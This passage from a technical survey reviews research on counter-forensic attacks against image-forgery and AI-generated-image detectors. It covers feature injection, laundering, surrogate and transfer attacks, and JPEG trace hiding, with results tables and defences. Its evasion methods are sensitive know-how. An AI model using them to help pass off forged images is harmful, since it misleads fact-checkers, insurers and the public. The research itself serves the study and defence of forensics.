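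Comesana and Perez-Gonzalez (2014) also solved this harder problem, in *The optimal attack to histogram-based forensic detectors is simple(x)*. Their main example was detectors based on Benford's law, according to which about 30% of numbers in many natural collections begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Compressing a JPEG image a second time disturbs these shares among its coefficients. They presented the first optimal attack on such detectors.

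Transportation theory also gives a limit on what the analyst can achieve. Barni and Tondi (2014) define the *security margin* of two data sources as the largest average distortion per sample at which an analyst can still tell them apart under attack, with the rates of both kinds of error shrinking exponentially with the number of samples.

Suppose one source produces pixels at levels 0 and 2 with equal probability, and another produces all four levels from 0 to 3 with equal probability. Turning the first into the second takes an average change of half a level per pixel. An attacker who is allowed that much change can leave no difference in the histogram, however large the image is. With a limit of 0.4, the attacker can complete only four fifths of the moves, and the levels end up with shares of 30, 20, 30 and 20% instead of 25% each. A near match like this would go unnoticed in eight pixels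 but can be easy to detect in a large image. In 10,000 independent pixels, level 0 would appear about 3,000 times instead of 2,500, a surplus of more than 11 standard deviations.

### Copying a measurement from a real photograph

Histograms are convenient for the attacker because each pixel contributes to the count separately. Many forensic features are more complicated, and the attacker may not even have a formula for them. Iuliani, Rossetto and colleagues (2014), in *Image counter-forensics based on feature injection*, assumed only that the attacker has a program that computes the feature f and can run it on any image. Given a forgery x and a real photograph y, their attack looks for an image z that

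minimises |f(z) − f(y)|, with |zₖ − xₖ| < Δ at every pixel k

The attacker estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and rerunning the program after each change. For an image of 512 × 512 pixels, one gradient takes 262,144 runs. Iuliani and colleagues made this manageable by cutting the image into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and attacking each block separately. A gradient for the whole image still takes the same number of runs, but each run processes only 256 pixels.

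The average over the blocks only approximates the feature of the whole image. With blocks of this size, the two differed by about 11 to 14% on average for the three features in the study. The attack corrects for this by overshooting the target. If the forgery has a feature value of 0.2 and the target is 0.5, the attack might aim for 0.8, then blend the result with the unattacked forgery until the value for the whole image is 0.5. The blending restores the smoothest parts of the image first, since changes are most visible there.

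The experiment used 100 photographs from a Nikon D90 as references and 100 images from a Canon camera as the starting point for the forgeries. Iuliani and colleagues gave every attacked image a different reference, so that the set as a whole would not show an unnatural pattern. No pixel could change by more than five levels. They then compared their attack with specialised attacks on the same traces. The AUC measures how well a detector using the feature could separate attacked images from the Nikon photographs:

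| Trace | Feature injection: AUC | PSNR | Specialised attack: AUC | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.51 | 54.3 dB | 0.56 | 63.4 dB |
| Colour pattern | 0.51 | 51.7 dB | 0.25, 0.98 and 0.98 (three versions) | 45.9, 47.9 and 49.7 dB |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.59 | 42.8 dB | 0.78 | 41.7 dB |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 0.62 | 41.3 dB | 0.79 | 40.9 dB |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 0.69 | 38.1 dB | 0.80 | 40.6 dB |

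The ideal AUC for this attacker is 0.5 rather than 0. If attacked images match the values of real photographs, reversing the detector's rule doesn't help an analyst. The first version of the colour-pattern attack had an AUC of 0.25, which means that the attacked images usually scored as *more* authentic than real ones. An analyst who noticed could reverse the rule and get an AUC of 0.75. Similarly, reversing Carlini and Farid's detector would have picked out the images from their strongest gradient attack almost perfectly.

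The colour-pattern row also illustrates how narrow a targeted attack can be. Kirchner and Böhme's method of restoring this pattern fooled one detector on all 1,000 images in a test. Iuliani and colleagues used a different detector, which compares local prediction errors, and two of the method's three versions had almost no effect on it. Their implementation of the method may explain part of the difference.

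Iuliani and colleagues conclude that their approach is more successful and causes less distortion, but the claim about distortion is only partly true. For sensor noise, the specialised attack had a PSNR 9 dB higher than theirs, so its mean squared error was about an eighth as large. It also caused less distortion on the most heavily compressed images. The JPEG comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had designed or tested the competing attack against that feature.

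Each of these attacks covers a small class of detectors, those that use only the number the attack copies. None covers a detector that checks both sensor noise and the colour pattern, and Iuliani and colleagues left injecting several features at once to future work.

### Matching the statistics of generated images

This kind of attack does not depend on where the forged image came from. Suppose a family of detectors measures only the strength of detail in four frequency bands, from coarse to fine. A photograph has the values (8, 4, 2, 1) and a generated portrait has (8, 4, 2, 3). Reducing the portrait's finest band to a third of its strength gives it the photograph's values, so it passes every detector in the family. A detector that compares the fine detail in the red and green channels might still flag it.

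The attack by Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer is built for a class of detectors that all measure the difference between an image and its reconstruction. Where the AUC fell below 0.5, the attack overshot and made generated images harder to reconstruct than photographs. The component of RDD that resisted the attack does not measure this difference, so it is outside the class.

An attacker can also use a neural network to find the statistics to match. In a generative adversarial network, the generator learns to remove whatever differences the competing network finds. In their 2018 overview, Barni and colleagues considered generators trained to fool forensic tools as well as human viewers a serious threat. One such network could already remove the traces of median filtering, and they thought more were very likely to follow.

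But matching photographs well enough to fool one network may not fool another. StyleGAN was trained against an opposing network in this way, yet the detector that Carlini and Farid studied could tell its images from photographs almost perfectly before the attack. StyleGAN's training rewarded realism in general, so a generator trained specifically against forensic features might do better, but it would still remove only the differences that its opposing network could find.

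### The limiting case

The most ambitious version of the attack would match every statistic at once. Böhme and Kirchner call an attack ε-reliable if the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between authentic and attacked images is at most ε. If ε is small, such an attack comes close to matching every statistic.

Pinsker's inequality turns ε into a limit on accuracy. Let T be the largest possible difference between the share of attacked images and the share of authentic images that any rule could flag. If both kinds of image are equally common, the best possible accuracy is ½ + T/2. Pinsker's inequality states that, with D measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm),

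T ≤ √(D/2)

If ε is 0.02 nats, T is at most √0.01 = 0.1, and no detector can be right more than 55% of the time. An ε of 0.08 raises the limit to 60%. This limit can be close to the accuracy a detector achieves. In the earlier example of a pattern found in 10% of originals and 50% of attacked images, the divergence was 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. The inequality limits a detector that uses only this feature to about 71% accuracy, and flagging every image with the pattern achieves 70%.

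This limit applies to a single image. The divergences of independent images add up, so if an analyst knows that ten images all come from the same source, the total is 0.2 nats and the limit rises to about 66%. With a hundred images, the total is 2 nats and the inequality no longer rules out perfect accuracy. An attacker who posts many forgeries to a website therefore needs a much better match per image than one who submits a single photograph.

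Nobody can calculate ε for real images, even with much more data, because there are too many possible images. Even an 8-bit grey picture of 8 × 8 pixels has 256⁶⁴ possible versions, a number with 155 digits. Almost every photograph in a collection occurs exactly once, so counting how often each image appears doesn't give useful probabilities. Two collections from the same camera would probably have no image in common, so D calculated directly from the counts would be infinite, even though both collections come from the same distribution.

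Böhme and Kirchner add that convincing forgeries are even harder to sample than photographs, because each one takes time and skill to make and depends on the original picture. The large collections available at the time mostly contained simple forgeries, made by copying patches from the same or another image without careful finishing.

An attacker can measure the divergence of a particular statistic, such as the histogram, but this gives only a lower limit on the divergence of the full images, because calculating a statistic can lose information and never adds any. A high value for one statistic proves that an attack is detectable, but even if the value is zero, the analyst may still be able to detect the attack with another statistic. Böhme and Kirchner therefore describe forensics and counter-forensics as a competition for the best model of images, in which neither side can know that its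 own model is good enough.

### Laundering

The simplest attack on a broad class of detectors is laundering, in which the forger uses ordinary image processing to destroy the traces. This requires no matching or surrogate detector, and phones include the necessary software. Barni and colleagues note that the attacker can easily control the distortion, which is often difficult in attacks that work on a detector's features. In their 2018 overview, they report that such processing was very effective even against general manipulation detectors that combine a support vector machine with a large set of features.

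Laundering, like histogram matching, makes forged and authentic images harder to tell apart, but it does so by degrading the authentic images rather than repairing the forged ones. Suppose a website stores only even grey levels and rounds odd ones down. The edited row of eight pixels, with the histogram (4, 0, 4, 0), passes through unchanged, while the real photograph's histogram changes from (2, 2, 2, 2) to (4, 0, 4, 0). No histogram detector can then tell them apart. Putting authentic and forged images through the same processing can reduce the divergence between them but never increase it.

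Laundering works in this example because genuine pictures on that website also have gaps in their histograms. Anywhere else, the gaps would still be suspicious.

According to Böhme and Kirchner, an attacker who exploits a weakness in a detector's model deliberately pushes the image in the direction of the boundary and just across it, whereas a launderer only needs the image to end up somewhere outside the region that the detector labels as manipulated. Laundering is therefore cruder, and some evidence survives it. Even in a scan of a newspaper photograph, which is a very coarse copy of the scene, an analyst may still see that the light falls on two people from different directions.

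### Robustness and security

A detector must be robust to ordinary processing to be secure against deliberate attacks, because a forger can recompress a picture too. But robustness isn't enough, because a forger can do many other things, and the detector that Carlini and Farid attacked was robust to ordinary processing without being secure.

Researchers who present a new detector usually report how its performance falls as JPEG compression gets stronger. Böhme and Kirchner consider this a good indicator of average reliability, but one that permits no conclusion about the worst case. It shows how well the detector works on images from people who aren't trying to deceive it and from the least sophisticated attackers.

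Recent detectors of generated images may lack even that much robustness. For example, one resize and a JPEG save degraded the trained versions of Pandey's autoencoder detector far more than they degraded a detector that relies on picture content. Many websites routinely resize and recompress uploaded pictures, so a generated image could lose the trace that the autoencoder detector relies on without anyone intending to hide it.

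The comparison suggests that how well laundering works depends as much on the statistic the forensic algorithm measures as on the strength of the processing. A decoder leaves faint traces in the fine detail that compression discards first, while almost any processing that leaves a picture recognisable preserves its content.

### What a laundered file can no longer claim to be

Böhme and Kirchner distinguish three kinds of image. An *original* comes straight from the camera. A *plausible* image has undergone only processing that is acceptable in its context, and a *manipulated* image has undergone any other processing. Laundering can make a manipulated image look plausible but not original. Whether that is enough depends on who receives the picture. Shrinking and compressing are normal for images on the web. A glossy magazine may allow its photographers some colour correction but no loss of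 quality, and scientific journals have their own codes of conduct.

The strength of the traces as evidence of forgery depends on what the sender claims about the file. Suppose that 90% of the honest pictures people email to an insurer show signs of repeated compression, and so do 95% of laundered forgeries. The signs are then only 1.06 times as likely in a laundered forgery as in an honest picture, so they are almost no evidence of forgery. But if the sender claims that the file is an untouched camera original, and only 1% of files honestly submitted as originals show the signs, they are 95 times as likely in a laundered forgery as in an honest file.

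Böhme and Kirchner recommend demanding higher image quality as a defence against attacks that exploit a lack of robustness, which analysts can do by asking for the original. A forger who has only a recompressed file must refuse, invent an excuse or try to restore a camera's traces, which is much harder. The request is less useful when an honest sender might not have the original either, as with a picture that has been passed around on social media.

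The distinction between original and processed images is also not always clear. Modern cameras sharpen, enhance and compress pictures internally, so an unedited original may contain traces that resemble later editing. Owners of some cameras can install modified firmware to run their own processing inside the device.

A forger can also photograph a printed or displayed forgery. The new file comes straight from a camera and contains that camera's sensor noise, so the forger can truthfully call it an original, even though the event it depicts never happened. Böhme and Kirchner acknowledge this as a blind spot in their theory, which treats every unprocessed camera image as authentic.

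## Attacks prepared on one detector and used on another

A forger who has no access to a detector can attack a surrogate instead and hope that the altered image also fools the original detector. Such an attack falls between the two kinds described so far because it follows the score of one particular network, as a gradient attack does, but has to work on a detector whose decision rule the forger has never seen, as histogram matching does.

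Whether an attack is targeted or indiscriminate by algorithm depends on whom the forger wants to deceive. If an insurer checks photographs with one in-house detector, a driver who trains a surrogate to imitate it is carrying out a targeted attack. Someone who posts a forged news photograph has to expect several fact-checkers with different tools, and an attack meant to deceive all of them is indiscriminate. Both forgers might produce the same file, but the second forger's file has to get past every detector. If an attack has an 80% chance of transferring to any given detector, and the detectors err independently, its chance of getting past five detectors is only 33%.

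### Why a change may carry over

The earlier linear detector flags an image if 3a + 4b is above 5, and an image at (2, 1) passes if the forger moves it a distance of 1, to (1.4, 0.2). Suppose this detector is only the surrogate, and the real one flags an image if 4a + 3b is above 5. The same move lowers the real score from 11 to 6.2, so the image is still flagged. If the forger moves the image a quarter further in the same direction, to (1.25, 0), the real score falls to 5 and the image passes.

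Now suppose the real detector flags an image if 4a − 3b is above 3. The image scores 5 both before and after the attack, however much the forger alters it, because 4a and 3b change by the same amount.

In general, a change of length t in the direction that works best on the surrogate lowers a linear detector's score by

t · ‖w‖ · cos θ

where w is the real detector's weight vector and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's. The cosine is 0.96 in the first case and 0 in the second. In a neural network the gradient takes the place of the weights and varies from point to point, so the formula is only a guide for small changes. Still, it separates two reasons for failure. Either the forger didn't go far enough, or the two detectors look at different things.

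### Different training data and different designs

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, published in 2019 by Barni, Kallas and colleagues, tests whether an attack prepared on one detector of edited images also works on another. For general classifiers, it cites a 2016 paper by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, which found that an attack on a surrogate has a good chance of working on the target too.

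The experiments used two network designs, a shallow one with three convolutional layers, the first of them constrained to suppress the scene, and a deeper one with nine. Separate versions detected shrinking to 80% and median filtering over 5 × 5 pixels. Each network was trained on images from either RAISE, which supplied about 2,000 uncompressed photographs from three cameras, or VISION, which supplied the same number of lightly compressed ones from phones and tablets. Without an attack, the networks were 96.6 to 99.5% accurate.

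One of the two attacks, I-FGSM, repeats the fast gradient sign step until the image passes. The other, JSMA, changes only the few pixels that influence the answer most. Each had a strong and a weak setting, and each test used 500 edited patches of 128 × 128 pixels. On the network they were prepared for, the attacks succeeded at least 97.9% of the time. The table gives the success rates on the second network, in per cent:

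| What differs | Edit | I-FGSM, strong | I-FGSM, weak | JSMA, strong | JSMA, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (RAISE to VISION) | Shrinking | 69.2 | 4.9 | 78.2 | 11.5 |
| Data (VISION to RAISE) | Shrinking | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data (RAISE to VISION) | Median filter | 84.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Data (VISION to RAISE) | Median filter | 94.1 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Design (shallow to deep) | Shrinking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
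| Design (shallow to deep) | Median filter | 82.5 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | Shrinking | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Median filter | 79.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The success rate was below 20% in 26 of the 32 tests, and Barni and colleagues conclude that attacks on forensic networks generally don't transfer. They mention earlier work on camera-model identification in which transferred attacks succeeded at most 40% of the time.

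That conclusion depends a good deal on the strength of the attack. Strong I-FGSM transferred in all four tests on median filtering and in one of the four on shrinking. It is fairly crude, though, changing pixels by about 2.5 grey levels on average (a PSNR of 40 dB), compared with about a quarter of a grey level for the weak version, and leaving visible artefacts in smooth areas. Nowroozi and colleagues later wrote in a survey that the study "proved" that attacks don't transfer between such detectors, which is more than it claims. The study recommends tests with more editing operations and with attacks that go further past the boundary.

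Transfer was also asymmetric. For shrinking, 69.2% of strong I-FGSM attacks prepared on the RAISE network also fooled the VISION network, but only 0.2% worked in the other direction. Barni and colleagues suspect that what a network learns depends partly on the image collection. In the linear model, the angle between two detectors is the same in both directions, and the size of the change was also the same in this test, so the angle alone can't explain the asymmetry. Edited images may lie closer to the VISION network's boundary than to the RAISE network's.

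JSMA may transfer badly because it changes so few pixels that its changes are specific to one network. It also stops soon after the score for "original" passes the threshold of 0.5. The network under attack typically gave patches altered by JSMA a score between 0.5 and 0.6, while those altered by I-FGSM often scored above 0.9. Barni and colleagues suggest that the results differed between the two edits because median filtering is so easy to detect that both designs learn similar features for it.

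### Detectors of different types

An experiment from 2018 makes this last explanation doubtful. *Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against CNN-based Image Forgery Detectors*, by Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, compares four detectors that differ from one another much more than two networks of unequal depth do. The first feeds SPAM features to a support vector machine. The second is the shallow network that Barni and colleagues also used. The third is a small network built to compute SPAM features and then trained further. The fourth is Xception, a general image network with 42 layers.

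The attack was a single gradient step that changed every pixel by one grey level, the smallest change that survives rounding. Before it, all four detectors caught at least 98.5% of the edited images in the table. The figures are the percentages that each still caught after an attack prepared on the shallow network:

| Edit | Shallow network (attacked) | SPAM with support vector machine | SPAM-based network | Xception |
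|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| JPEG compression, quality 70 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.2 |
| Enlargement by 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 0 | 86.7 | 45.4 | 10.5 |
| Median filter, 7 × 7 | 0 | 99.2 | 100 | 26.6 |

Here, attacks on resized images transferred, but attacks on median-filtered images often didn't. Barni and colleagues found the reverse. The experiments differ in filter size, resizing direction and attack strength, and I don't expect either pattern to hold for resizing or median filtering in general.

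Attacks didn't always transfer between detectors with shared features either. An attack on the SPAM-based network cut that network's detection rate for the 3 × 3 median filter to 6.4%, but the detection rate of the support vector machine, whose features the network was designed to reproduce, was still 92.3%.

In a preprint of the study, Gragnaniello and colleagues call their attacks targeted because each is designed against one specific detector, and contrast them with universal methods. They attribute the failures to the noise, which apparently exploits weaknesses of one detector without restoring what the median filter destroyed. They therefore tried a generative adversarial network that learns to restore median-filtered images. With the competing network from its original design, Xception still caught about 90% of the restored images. With a stronger competing network, every detector caught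 fewer than half. This attack imitates the statistics of real photographs, so it is closer to histogram matching than to a gradient attack.

### Going further past the boundary

Most attack software stops as soon as the surrogate gives the wrong answer, which keeps distortion low but leaves the image close to the boundary. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, made attacks continue until the surrogate was wrong by a set margin. Before a network reports probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. With the logits z₀ for "original" and z₁ for "edited", their attack stops only when

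z₀ − z₁ > c

With c = 0 this is the ordinary attack. Stopping at a chosen PSNR controls the margin less well, because more distortion doesn't always move the image further from the boundary. In practice, the attack also becomes harder once the network is confident, because the gradient of its final probability is then almost zero and the attacker can't tell from it how to change the image.

Li and colleagues tested four attack methods on the two designs from the 2019 study and on VGG-16, a network made for recognising objects. The table shows transfer for one method, C&W, which looks for the least distortion that meets the condition:

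| Edit | What differs | Transfer and PSNR, c = 0 | Transfer and PSNR, largest c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | Data | 0.2%, 72.0 dB | 95.0%, 45.2 dB |
| Median filter | Design (VGG-16 to shallow) | 8.4%, 69.1 dB | 91.2%, 48.1 dB |
| Median filter | Both | 0%, 70.5 dB | 78.0%, 45.1 dB |
| Shrinking | Data | 9.8%, 68.3 dB | 39.2%, 45.9 dB |
| Shrinking | Design (VGG-16 to shallow) | 1.2%, 71.5 dB | 64.4%, 32.2 dB |
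| Shrinking | Both | 0.8%, 73.3 dB | 17.0%, 33.6 dB |
| Added noise | Data | 0.2%, 65.0 dB | 95.4%, 45.5 dB |

The rows for different data use the shallow network, trained on RAISE and then on VISION.

Distortion alone doesn't explain the improvement. For shrinking, strong I-FGSM in the 2019 study transferred from the shallow to the deeper design 0.2% of the time at 40 dB. With c = 50, the same method transferred between the same designs, again trained on RAISE, 66.2% of the time at 41.9 dB, which is slightly less distortion. The later version probably transferred better because it took many small steps, following the gradient as it changed. The 2019 version seems to have taken one big step and stopped, since its average and largest pixel changes were almost equal to the minimum step size.

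A larger margin does not always improve transfer. The C&W attack on shrunken images transferred from the shallow design to the deeper one 85.2% of the time with c = 80, but 80.4% with c = 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had moved so far that they crossed the second network's boundary twice and were again classified as edited. In the opposite direction, no setting with acceptable distortion transferred much more than 20% of the time.

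### Several surrogates at once

Even a small mismatch between the two detectors can stop an ordinary attack. In *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) trained networks to recognise added noise, blurring and median filtering. For each of six network designs, they kept the training images and settings the same and varied only the classes. One version had only the classes "unaltered" and "manipulated", another had a class for each operation, and a third had a class for each operation at each of five strengths. The attacker always aimed for "unaltered", which was a class in all three versions.

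I-FGSM fooled the version it was prepared for in 87 to 98% of cases on average. On the other versions, it succeeded in 0% of cases in all 36 combinations. An attack that used a trained generator did a little better on the other versions, succeeding in 4.5 to 25.9% of cases on average.

The experiment doesn't establish the cause, though, because Zhao and Stamm trained each network from scratch, so two versions differ in their training run as well as in their classes. They would have had to train a network twice with the same classes to find out whether retraining alone breaks the attack. It is also surprising that every combination gave zero, since the networks made some errors even without an attack.

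An attacker can respond by preparing the attack on several detectors together. In the linear example, this requires only a slightly larger change to the image. The shortest attack on the detector 3a + 4b > 5 does not change the score of the detector 4a − 3b > 3. Yet moving the image from (2, 1) to (1.08, 0.44) gets it past both. This move has length 1.08, which is 8% longer than the move needed for the first detector alone.

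Zhao, Chen and Stamm (2021), in *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network*, built such an attack. They trained a generator that takes an edited image and returns a version without the traces, by minimising

α·P + Σ βₛ·Cₛ + γ·A

P is the average pixel difference from the image before editing. Cₛ is a penalty that grows when surrogate s doesn't classify the image as "unaltered". A is a penalty for being recognised by a competing network that learns to spot the generator's output. The other symbols are weights.

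For each of the six designs, one generator was trained against the versions for all three lists of classes. On average, it fooled the three versions in 96, 98 and 99% of cases, with a PSNR of about 55 dB. This isn't transfer, because all three versions were used in training. But it shows that a single image can fool all three, so the earlier zeros can't be explained by incompatibility between the versions. The ordinary attack wasn't set up to find such an image.

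Zhao and colleagues report that the attack also transfers to networks with a different design that someone else trained on different photographs. They say this transfer depends heavily on training the generator with matched pairs, in which each pixel of the edited image corresponds to one in the original. Resizing breaks that correspondence, so they expect the attack to transfer less well when the edit is resizing.

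Boato, De Natale and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics*, took a simpler route and attacked two detectors one after the other. Their attack hides a pasted-in object and makes the detector mark an innocent area, the decoy, instead. The table gives the AUC for locating the real forgery, so lower values are better for the attacker:

| Detector, collection | No attack | Attack on this detector | Attack on the other one | Both, this one last | Both, this one first |
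|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF-SC, DSO-1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| EXIF-SC, Columbia | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Noiseprint, DSO-1 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Noiseprint, Columbia | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

An attack on Noiseprint had almost no effect on EXIF-SC. Attacking one detector and then the other worked against both, although on DSO-1 the second attack partly undid the first when Noiseprint was attacked first. The attacker needs the feature extractors of both detectors, so this is two targeted attacks on one image. It doesn't help against a third detector that the attacker doesn't know about.

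### Transfer or general fragility

A high success rate on a second detector doesn't prove that the attack transferred, because that detector might fail on any image with that much noise. The control is to add random noise of the same size to unattacked copies of the same images. Suppose 80% of attacked images pass the second detector. If 75% pass with random noise instead, preparing the attack on the first detector raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, whereas if 2% pass, it raised the rate by 78 points.

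Random noise should have very little effect on a linear detector's score. In an image with n pixels, the cosine between random noise and any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, or 0.008 for a 128 × 128 patch. An attack of the same strength with a cosine of 0.1 would move the score about 13 times as far, and always in the intended direction, whereas noise moves it the wrong way half the time. Real detectors can be much more sensitive to noise than this, because noise may hide the trace they look for. For example, median filtering and blurring remove fine detail, and noise of any kind puts some back.

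Another useful control would be to subtract the attack's pattern instead of adding it. If the pattern exploits a direction that two detectors share, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects on the score, at least for small changes. If the detector is just fragile, both should do similar damage.

None of the transfer figures above has a random-noise control, but some of the experiments contain a partial substitute. The best evidence of real transfer is probably Li and colleagues' result for added noise, where the forger wants a noisy image to pass as clean. More random noise should make the image look noisier, so an attack that gets 95.4% of such images past a second network must be doing something more specific than adding random noise. Their results for shrinking are also fairly convincing, because the single-step attack of 2019 had shown that the deeper design can tolerate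 changes about as large as those their attack makes.

The high figures for median filtering in the 2019 study are harder to interpret. Strong I-FGSM succeeded 80 to 94% of the time whatever the mismatch. This could mean that the networks had learned similar features, or that 2.5 grey levels of any noise were enough to hide the filter. Some of Gragnaniello and colleagues' figures suggest even more strongly that the detectors were fragile. After an attack prepared on the SPAM-based network, all four detectors caught nearly the same share of strongly blurred images, between 32.2 and 32.8%, although noise tailored to one detector's weaknesses should have hurt that detector most.

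On the Columbia images, a mimicry attack prepared on EXIF-SC lowered Noiseprint's AUC for the real forgery from 0.85 to 0.70, half the drop caused by attacking Noiseprint directly. This looks more like general damage than transfer, because a transferred attack should also have made Noiseprint mark the decoy. Noiseprint's AUC for the decoy was 0.50, the level of chance, compared with 1.00 under a direct attack.

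### Detectors of generated images

From the start, attacks have appeared to transfer more easily between detectors of generated images. Carlini and Farid's transfer attack reduced the target detector's AUC to 0.22. Damage that only erased the detector's cues would tend to bring its AUC to about 0.5, so the lower value suggests that the target shared a weakness with the detector on which the attack was prepared.

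Eddoubi and colleagues applied the idea of several surrogates to newer detectors in the RAID dataset of 2025, preparing its images against seven detectors together. When other detectors fail on these images, a serious alternative explanation to transfer is that those detectors are fragile. The attacks on single detectors could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, and if every pixel changes by that much, the PSNR is only 24 dB. A detector that has nothing in common with the seven could fail on such an image.

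When an experiment alters both real photographs and generated images, as those single-detector attacks did, the AUC helps to distinguish the two explanations. Random noise doesn't depend on an image's label, so it can make real and generated images indistinguishable to a detector but shouldn't systematically reverse their ranking. An AUC well below 0.5 on a detector outside the group would therefore be good evidence of transfer, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.6 could have either explanation.

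When detectors share a component, an attacker who knows that component doesn't have to guess what the detectors have in common. In the attack by Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, the shared component is an autoencoder.

Experiments also need to compare the attack with ordinary processing. If an attack does no more damage than resizing an image and saving it as a JPEG, using a surrogate has added nothing. Some detectors, including three of those that Ding and colleagues tested, miss nearly all images from recent generators even without an attack. Almost any attack would seem to transfer perfectly to those three unless the experiment counts only images that the detector caught before the attack.

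## Defences and the kind of attack each one stops

An attack that hides one trace has to change the image, which can leave a new trace. The best-documented example is hiding JPEG compression, which researchers attempted and exposed in several rounds between about 2010 and 2014.

### Looking for the attack's own traces

An attack by Stamm, Liu and colleagues uses noise to fill the gaps that compression leaves in the histograms of an image's JPEG coefficients. Böhme and Kirchner explain that, in photographs that have never been compressed, the coefficients at almost every frequency roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides:

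f(y) = (λ/2) · exp(−λ·|y|)

The attacker estimates λ from the compressed image, then spreads out the coefficients in each histogram peak in the proportions the curve predicts. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 20 ends up between 15 and 25, most likely towards the lower end.

Stamm, Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 244 images, using a program that estimates step sizes. The program still recognised 4% of the attacked images as compressed when the original quality was 90, 7% when it was 70 and 18% when it was 50. They didn't report a false-alarm rate, so these results are hard to judge. If the program also flags 4% of uncompressed images, it did no better than chance against the attack at quality 90.

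Compression also leaves faint edges between the blocks. A companion attack hides them with a median filter and a little noise, and it worked well against one measure of blockiness except when compression was extreme. Böhme and Kirchner were cautious about this result because earlier attempts to hide block edges, in images with secret messages, had fooled only the measure they were designed for, and analysts could easily detect them with a different one.

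The coefficient noise also has a weakness, because it never moves a coefficient out of the range that rounds to its old value. Suppose the step is 10 and the noise turns the coefficients 0, 10, 20 and −10 into 3, 8, 23 and −12. Saving the image again with a step of 10 removes the noise by restoring the old values. Saving it with a step of 3 gives 3, 9, 24 and −12, which keeps most of the noise. An analyst who doesn't know the original step can try many and look for one at which the image suddenly becomes cleaner.

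In *Countering JPEG anti-forensics* (2011), Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro recompressed suspect images at different quality settings and measured the noise in the results. They correctly detected 97% of the forged images and could accurately estimate the original quality setting. Their later detector, in *Revealing the trace of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* (2013), works with any table of step sizes. Its average accuracy was 93%, or above 99% excluding images with nearly lossless compression. Those images are probably difficult because their very small steps leave hardly any gap for the attack to fill with noise.

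The attacker could try to add less noise, but in *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics* (2011), the same researchers found that a version of the attack adjusted to preserve the picture's appearance didn't completely hide the compression. Lai and Böhme also examined the JPEG case in *Countering Counter-Forensics* (2011). In 2012, Böhme and Kirchner reported that recent work had cast doubt on both the attack's image quality and the claim that it was undetectable.

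*A variational approach to JPEG anti-forensics* (2013) describes a newer attack, which replaces the median filter with a method that smooths block edges by reducing the total difference between neighbouring pixels. It then adjusts the image further to defeat a detector of the earlier attack type. *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* (2014) starts with similar smoothing, which recovers part of the lost coefficient information, and uses that information to adapt the noise to each part of the image. It reports defeating existing detectors of both compression and trace hiding, with a "reasonable loss of image quality". The 97% from 2011 applies to one way of adding noise, so an analyst shouldn't expect it to hold for these later attacks.

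This defence can work against attacks on a single algorithm or on a whole class of them, but only against one attack at a time. The coefficient noise threatens every detector that uses only coefficient histograms, but Valenzise and colleagues detected it with a measurement that those detectors don't use. De Rosa and colleagues detected histogram matching in a similar way, with a co-occurrence matrix. In both cases, the analysts already knew which attack they were looking for.

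### Training on attacked images

An analyst can add attacked images to the detector's training data as further examples of manipulation, instead of building a separate test for every attack. Nobody can include every possible attack, so Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi used only those that had damaged the detector most in *Higher-Order, Adversary-Aware, Double JPEG-Detection via Selected Training on Attacked Samples*.

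A detector that resists a strong attack should also resist weaker ones. Suppose a feature is about 0 in original images and 10 in edited ones. One attack lowers the edited value to 6, and a stronger one lowers it to 3. A detector trained on the stronger attack sets its threshold below 3, so it catches both. The lower threshold doesn't help against an attack that changes a different feature, and it will raise more false alarms on originals with unusually high values.

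For detectors that use only coefficient histograms, the strongest attack within a given limit on pixel changes is known. In earlier work, a detector trained on that attack also resisted other attacks of the same class, such as one that repairs only the leading digits of the coefficients. Barni and colleagues wanted to cover a wider range of attacks, for which nobody had worked out the strongest one, so they chose the attack to train on by experiment.

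Their detector is a support vector machine with 960 features, which describe both pixels and JPEG coefficients. It distinguishes images saved once, at quality 85, from images saved at a lower quality, possibly attacked, and then saved at 85. The attacks that damaged it most were the hiding of block edges and a reduction in size by 10%. Training on one of these didn't help against the other, so Barni and colleagues included both. The table gives the AUC for a selection of the tests:

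| What happened between the two saves | Used in retraining? | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hiding of block edges | Yes | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking, bicubic interpolation | Yes | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Median filter | No | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Rotation by 5°, bicubic interpolation | No | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Shrinking, nearest-neighbour interpolation | No | 0.58 | 0.80 |
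| Noise removal | No | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Local contrast enhancement | No | 0.98 | 0.92 |

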